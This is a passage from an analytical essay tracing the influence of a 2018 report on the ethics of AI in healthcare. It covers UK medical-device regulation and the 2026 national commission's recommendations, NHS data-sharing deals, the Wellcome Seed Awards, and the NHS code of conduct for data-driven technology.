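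The number of health bodies involved has been a more lasting problem. Fenech and Buston called the field crowded and warned of gaps between regulators. The Commission's minutes still list several separate sources of assurance, including device regulation, clinical safety standards, professional regulation and evaluation by NICE, which advises the NHS on what treatments to use.

As of late 2026, Britain regulates medical AI mainly through its rules for medical devices. These apply to a program if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, and scrutiny increases with the risk class. For most devices in Class I, the lowest, manufacturers declare their own compliance and then register with the MHRA. Many AI products are in this class, and the Commission concluded that some may need more oversight before use.

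The MHRA does not regulate software as a medical device if it only transcribes or summarises a consultation, drafts letters or suggests clinical codes for a clinician to review. One argument for this exemption is that the clinician can correct the draft. But a busy clinician may not, and a summary that omits a patient's chest pain could mislead the next doctor as badly as a wrong diagnosis.

The report asked whether existing rules could cope with AI. A national commission into AI regulation later issued a call for evidence, which drew 761 responses between December 2025 and February 2026, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Of those who responded, 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance, 65% wanted more done to monitor products after they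 reach the market, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. People who answer such calls usually have a stake in the outcome, so the figures are a better guide to opinion among developers, clinicians and campaigners than among the public.

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) announced on 6 October that the government had accepted all of them. The main change would be to supervise products throughout their working life instead of assessing them only once, before sale. The MHRA would also gain stronger enforcement powers, including the power to fine manufacturers that break the rules.

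### Programs that change after approval

The report's last sub-question on regulation is about programs that change, either by learning continuously from new cases or through updates from the manufacturer. Hospitals may no longer be using the version the regulator has evidence about. But forbidding changes would also be risky, because a tool trained on images from one generation of scanners may do badly on images from the next.

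The Commission wants the MHRA to be able to authorise changes in advance. For example, a manufacturer might submit a plan to retrain its tumour detector on images from new scanners, and to release the update only if the program finds at least as many tumours as before in a fixed set of test scans. If the MHRA approved the plan, the manufacturer would not need a new approval for each update that followed it. This should work well for planned updates, but it is harder to apply to a program that learns from every patient, since there may be no pause between versions in which to run the test.

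The Commission proposes authorising new products in stages, which it compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would use a new model under close supervision while the developer gathered evidence for fuller approval. Patients might get useful tools sooner, but the first patients would in effect be helping to test the product, which strengthens the case for telling them.

All of this relies on monitoring, but a tool's missed tumours are harder to detect than its false alarms, which the next test usually reveals. Nobody knows about a missed tumour until the patient falls ill, and someone then has to connect the diagnosis, perhaps made at a different hospital, to the earlier scan. In the MHRA's September announcement, Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems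 to monitor AI at the necessary scale.

The MHRA is trying out methods in AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with developers and health services on real products. The third phase, which opened for applications in October, covers how to monitor tools after hospitals start using them.

The government's acceptance has not yet changed the rules. The MHRA promised to publish draft guidance on managing changes by December 2026, consult in 2027 on how to classify AI devices, and set out a timetable for all 44 recommendations by spring 2027. For now, manufacturers work under a framework that the Commission thinks was designed for products that change less.

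### Openness and trade secrets

Fenech and Buston emphasise openness most when discussing what makes algorithms and their makers trustworthy. An organisation that is open about its work can demonstrate its competence and motives, and people are less likely to suspect that private interests have captured it. They cite an Open Data Institute survey of 2,000 people across Europe, in which 94% said that trust in an organisation matters when deciding whether to share data with it.

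This evidence is about what leads people to trust an organisation, which is easier to study than whether it deserves their trust. A company could publish a great deal about its values and still sell a poor product. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, argues that much of the hoped-for innovation cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate, evaluate and deploy AI. This seems right for medicine, where few patients could judge a program even if they had its code.

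Developers object that too much compulsory openness would give away their intellectual property and discourage investment. This conflict is limited because the information that patients and hospitals most need is rarely secret. A company can publish how often its tool misses tumours, which patients it was tested on and what has gone wrong since, while keeping its code private. The Commission's proposal takes this approach, with a public, searchable source of safety information on individual devices, including adverse incidents. The regulator may need to see more, but can do so in confidence.

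### What the NHS should get for its data

Public bodies and companies collaborate on medical AI because the NHS controls patient records, while technology companies have much of the money and many of the specialists. The report asks what form of collaboration is most ethical and how to reconcile private profit with public benefit.

People's views on sharing health data with companies depend partly on the alternative. In a Wellcome workshop study of 246 patients and health professionals, 17% opposed giving companies access to their data for research. When the question tied access to possible benefits, 61% said they would rather share the data with companies than miss out. Few people seem to object to commercial involvement on principle, but a hospital can't use these findings to decide what to charge companies for data.

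Fenech and Buston point out that taxpayers fund the NHS, which looks after the data, but may never benefit directly from the tools built with the data. A hospital could ask for a fee, a share of the revenue, or free use of the finished product. A fee is certain, but may be far too low if the product succeeds. A share of revenue avoids this but gives the hospital a financial interest in a tool it ought to judge impartially. Free use benefits patients most directly, but only at the hospital that made the deal, and it may discourage that hospital from switching to a better product. A national agreement could spread the benefits more widely, and would spare hospitals from negotiating with companies that know far more about what the data are worth.

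The government moved in this direction soon after it launched NHSX, the unit in charge of NHS technology policy, in July 2019. NHSX confirmed a ban on exclusive data-sharing agreements between hospitals and companies and took responsibility for enforcing it. Critics had worried that earlier exclusive deals were poor value. A company with sole access to a hospital's records can keep competitors from building a rival tool, and the hospital cannot offer the same data to anyone else. Companies can argue that preparing and labelling records is expensive and that a rival could profit from their work. But a hospital could let the company keep its own labels while making the underlying records available to others.

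It is unclear whether the ban still applies in its original form. NHSX became part of NHS England in 2022, and the Commission's proposals on contracts, as HTN describes them, cover safety, not exclusivity or price. Exclusive deals would be hard to reconcile with the Health Data Research Service's single application route for approved researchers, but that does not amount to an enforceable rule against them.

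Even a well-enforced ban would only partly answer the report's last sub-question, which asks what happens when a few private companies hold much of the intellectual property. Ten companies may have access to the same scans, but the one that builds the best model can keep it secret and sell it to every hospital. If its rivals then give up, the NHS will have no other supplier.

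## Who used the report, and for what?

Wellcome, which had commissioned the report, made the most use of it. In 2018 it ran a round of research grants on the subject and told applicants to read the report first. The three authors later helped to write government guidance for developers of health AI, and other organisations cited the report or translated its questions. The citations are the weakest evidence of influence, because they show only that somebody knew of the report.

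### Wellcome's grant round

A Seed Award was a small grant for developing an idea into a larger application. Wellcome usually gave £25,000 to £100,000 over 12 to 18 months for pilot studies, early data collection or meetings between collaborators. In this round it accepted only proposals on the ethical, social and political challenges of AI in healthcare and biomedical research, a topic close to the report's title. The call reprinted the ten questions. Wellcome's first criterion for judging applications was how the idea addressed the challenges in the call.

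Applicants could propose other challenges, so the report guided the competition without limiting it. Wellcome was already interested in AI when it commissioned the report, so the round doesn't show that the report created that interest. Wellcome was also funding similar work through other schemes. Wellcome Trust's *Delivering Care Through AI Systems* (2018) records a grant of £140,538 for work on ethical guidance for policymakers and developers. Wellcome awarded it on 8 May, weeks after the report came out, so the applicant had probably applied before the report was published.

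The timing also limits how much the report could have shaped the Seed Award proposals. It appeared in April and Wellcome made the awards on 26 July, so applicants had to read it and write their proposals, and Wellcome had to reach a decision, in less than four months. Some applicants probably already had a project in mind.

Identifying the grants takes some care because Wellcome ran another themed round that summer. Oxford Law Faculty's *Wellcome Trust Seed Awards in Humanities and Social Science* advertised a round on regulation and health with a deadline of 26 June. A project on legal liability for AI could have suited either round.

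Wellcome Genome Campus' *Wellcome Trust seed award in Humanities and Social Science* (2018) places Richard Milne's award under the AI theme, and the University of Sheffield does the same for Annamaria Carusi's. Four other AI projects received awards from the same committee on the same day as Milne's. They almost certainly belonged to the AI round too, because the regulation round had closed only a month earlier, leaving very little time to review its applications. The PHG Foundation and the University of Edinburgh also held Seed Awards for work on AI in health, probably from this round, though their project descriptions do not name it.

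| Grantholder | Subject | Amount | Closest of the ten questions | In the AI round? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Skopek | Liability for harm | £55,719 | 5, algorithmic and human decisions | Almost certainly |
| Gabrielle Samuel | University research ethics | £84,751 | 7, regulation | Almost certainly |
| Richard Milne | Dementia assessment | £88,369 | 2, medical data | Confirmed |
| Mercedes Bunz | Public data and private partners | £57,307 | 10, public and private collaboration | Almost certainly |
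| Rune Nyrup | Explainability | £86,561 | 3, transparency and explainability | Almost certainly |
| Alison Hall, PHG Foundation | Black-box medicine | Not stated | 3, transparency and explainability | Probably |
| Annamaria Carusi | AI in hospital practice | Not stated | 9, trustworthiness | Confirmed |
| University of Edinburgh team | Relationships between people and AI | Not stated | 1, human relationships | Probably |

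The five awards of 26 July totalled £372,707. None of the eight projects was mainly about health inequality, although Wellcome may have funded other projects in the round.

### What the projects studied

Skopek planned to compare negligence with two other legal approaches to harm from AI: product liability and new legislation written for the purpose, according to Wellcome Trust's *Liability for Harms Caused by Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2018). Product liability depends on whether the product was defective, so a manufacturer may have to pay even if it took care.

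Skopek's summary takes its question from the House of Lords committee on AI, which had called liability crucial to continuing innovation. Neither his summary nor the other four from 26 July mention the Future Advocacy report by name, though Samuel's has numbered references with no reference list, so it may cite the report. This is only weak evidence that the report had no influence, since applicants have little reason to list their reading in a short public summary. The call, rather than the grants, is therefore the best evidence of the report's effect.

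Bunz's project is the closest match to one of the report's narrower questions, about what happens when a few companies hold much of the intellectual property. Wellcome Trust's *Public data, private collaborator* (2018) describes a plan to compare uses of machine learning in eye medicine, interview the people involved and hold two workshops. Bunz was concerned that companies might come to own medical knowledge as well as products. For example, if a company's program learned to recognise an early sign of disease in retinal photographs and the company kept the program secret, the sign might never reach a textbook, even though public hospitals had supplied the photographs and expertise.

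Milne's project was about AI that detects dementia, and it covered two of the report's concerns. One was how to tell people about a diagnosis that also affects their families. The other was what counts as health data, because such tools may use information that wasn't collected for medical reasons. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics gives the example of software that infers something about a person's health from how they type. Wellcome Trust's *An empirical ethics study of the introduction of AI techniques* (2018) sets out a plan to ask experts, patients and the public which uses of such data are reasonable.

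Samuel's project matches the list less closely. The report's questions on regulation are mainly about the bodies that oversee medical products, whereas Wellcome Trust's *The ethical governance of Artificial Intelligence health research in Higher Education Institutions* (2018) is about how universities oversee their own researchers. University ethics procedures traditionally focus on study participants' risk, consent and privacy. A team that trains a program on existing records may meet all of these requirements and still produce a program that works badly for some patients. Samuel proposed to ask AI researchers whether the procedures helped them with decisions of this kind, and how responsible they felt for what happened to their work after the research ended.

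Two projects dealt with the black-box problem. Nyrup, a philosopher, planned three pilot studies on how AI might affect the understanding of disease mechanisms, clinicians' diagnostic reasoning and informed consent, according to Wellcome Trust's *Understanding Medical Black Boxes* (2018). Wellcome's *Transparency and black box medicine* (2018) describes the PHG Foundation's plan to work out what European data protection law requires developers and users to disclose, and to test its conclusions in separate meetings with doctors, patients and developers.

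The PHG Foundation's work led to a series of reports. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Mitchell and colleagues, 2020) considers separately whether people can interpret a model, why anyone ought to explain it, and whether the law requires an explanation. This is a useful way to divide the 2018 report's third question, because the answers can differ. A developer may be able to explain a model without being legally required to, or may owe patients an explanation that nobody yet knows how to give. The series also includes a framework to help developers judge how interpretable their models are.

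Carusi worked with a hospital unit in Sheffield that treats diseases of the lungs and blood vessels. Interchange Research's *Artificial Intelligence in the Clinic* lists three resulting papers, two of them on the early diagnosis of pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs). One of the three, on validation, describes trust as forming while people develop and test a tool. If that is right, a hospital that buys a finished tool may find it harder to trust than a hospital that helped build it, even if both see the same test results.

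The Edinburgh project produced a theoretical paper and 30 interviews. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Wellcome Trust Seed Award*, the paper examines how AI and robots are changing relationships between people and machines, including the emotional and physical sides of those relationships. The 2020 interviews were with people in several countries who develop or use these technologies. They can show what developers and practitioners expect, but they are a poor guide to how patients experience the change, the subject of the 2018 report's first question.

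Two of the five grants of 26 July were not due to begin until October 2019, and none was due to end before June 2021. The government published its guidance on explaining algorithms in October 2019, so the research that the report prompted came too late to help with it.

### The code of conduct

The government had first published its voluntary code of conduct for health technology in September 2018. *New guidance to help NHS patients benefit from digital technology* described it as a set of principles to protect patient data and ensure that the NHS used only the best products. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the government was already asking developers in this first version to be open about how their algorithms learned.

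The code therefore called for transparency before Future Advocacy worked on the guidance. The 2018 report may have influenced the code's first version, published five months later, but it was not the only possible source. Fenech and Buston say that the health department used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's earlier answers. The department revised the code in February 2019, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Government ‘Code of Conduct for data-driven health and care technology’* (2019) notes that the new version cites ethical principles from the Council's 2015 report.

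Officials presented the code as good for business. *Ethics is our competitive advantage* (2019), a government blog post, argued that responsible developers would have an edge over competitors and that clear boundaries would let the technology flourish without heavy regulation.

The revised code had ten principles. Joshi and Morley (2019) explain in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report they edited for NHSX, that most restated existing law or NHS guidance. Principle 7 was one of three that were new and needed further work. It asked developers to show what type of algorithm they were building, how they had considered the ethics of using the data, how they would validate the algorithm's performance and how it would fit into care.

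The section on Principle 7 lists six authors, starting with Buston, Fenech and Strukelj. The other three include Joshi and Morley, and NHSX also worked with academics, companies and patient groups, so Future Advocacy can't be credited with every proposal. Fenech and Buston describe Future Advocacy's role mainly as directing developers to existing tools.

### What the guidance proposed

Under the guidance, developers first work out whom a tool will affect. They fill in one table with each group's concerns about dignity, wellbeing, human connection and justice, and a second with the tool's likely effect on those concerns. They can fill the second table in traffic-light colours. Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients will miss appointments so that it can double-book the slots. The row for people on the waiting list might be green, but the row for patients with unreliable transport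 might be red, because they could arrive to find someone else in their slot.

Developers then go through five further steps:

- They report what kind of algorithm they have built and how they trained it. The guidance suggests a datasheet, which records where a dataset came from and what it contains, or a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it performs.
- They provide evidence that the tool works, including tests on independent datasets once suitable ones exist, and tell NHSX early on how they will keep auditing it.
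- They consider the effects on other services. A tool for patients with diabetes, for instance, may change the workload of heart and kidney clinics, which see many of the same people.
- They explain the tool to those who act on its results and those whom the results affect, and make clear how far a human took part in the decision.
- They explain who decided that this use of the algorithm was acceptable, and on what basis. Nurses and clinicians, for example, should help to develop a program that sets staff rotas.

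Finally, developers publish the results.

Several of these steps address questions from the 2018 report. The report asked what patients and clinicians want from explanations, and the guidance tells developers to find out what each group would consider meaningful. If an explanation is still too complicated for patients, the guidance says developers should support a body that patients trust, such as a charity for people with the disease, to act on their behalf. This is sensible, but it leaves developers to answer the question, and they have a commercial interest in the answer.

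The documents would also have revealed some problems more easily than others. A datasheet could show that a dataset contains few older women. A model card might not have revealed the fault in the American care-needs program, which was the choice to predict cost as a stand-in for need, rather than the accuracy of the predictions. The second table was more likely to reveal it, provided that the developer asked who would lose out from that choice.

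NHSX could only encourage developers to follow the code. In its survey of May and June 2019, almost a third of respondents said they were not following it or were not sure. The most common reason was that they hadn't known it existed. NHSX planned to make compliance an expectation in funding applications, and to build an online workbook with questions on each principle for developers to answer.

In January 2021 the health department replaced the code with a guide to good practice containing twelve principles, according to Covington's *UK's Department of Health and Social Care Publishes Updated Guidance* (2021).

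### Citations and a translation

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' briefing of May 2018 lists the report among recent publications on AI and otherwise cites it only once, for a statement that AI could inform treatment decisions by analysing clinical data, research and professional guidelines. The briefing also discusses bias, accountability, trust and the effects on patients at some length, citing the Lords committee and Reform but not Future Advocacy.

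The AHSN Network, a group of regional bodies that help the NHS adopt new products, cites the report twice in *Accelerating Artificial Intelligence in health and care* (2018), once as background and once as an "excellent overview of AI use cases". The network says that numerous reports already covered AI's benefits and implications, and that it wanted to find out what people were building. Of the 131 products and projects in its survey, 18% had regulatory approval and another 23% were seeking it.

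Yusuke Inoue translated Future Advocacy's summary into Japanese and marked the translation as provisional. It appears as an appendix to the papers of a research project for the Japanese health ministry.

Inoue also added short explanations, one of which shifts the meaning. After "transparency" he put a note in brackets about whether a few people monopolise knowledge and know-how. The English report uses transparency mostly to mean whether anyone can see how an algorithm works, and covers concentration of ownership separately, under the tenth question. It is less clear whether the project went on to use the list. An appendix shows that the researchers thought the questions worth having in Japanese, but not that the questions shaped any Japanese policy.

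### Later British policy

Later British work on health AI covers many of the same subjects. The Health Foundation has argued that existing ethics frameworks are insufficient and that a new approach should centre on responsibility. The national commission's recommendations of 2026 deal with liability, monitoring and what to tell patients. Other people were also raising these subjects in 2018, so the overlap doesn't show that the report influenced the later work. In May and June 2018 the AHSN Network asked 106 people working on health AI what would help it to succeed, and 88% rated an ethical framework for trust and transparency as very or extremely important. Yorkshire & Humber AHSN's *‘State of the nation’ report on use of AI* (2018) lists a code of conduct among the solutions the network proposed that September.

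The people involved also overlapped. Alison Hall and Johan Ordish of the PHG Foundation commented on a draft of the Nuffield Council's briefing before they wrote about black-box medicine for Wellcome. Eleonora Harwich, who co-wrote Reform's report, also co-wrote the part of NHSX's report that maps the regulators. An idea that appears in two of this group's documents may have passed from one to the other, or may have come into both from the same conversation.

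The 2018 report is not in the reference list of NHSX's report, but all three of its authors helped to write that report's section on Principle 7, so the missing citation is hard to interpret.
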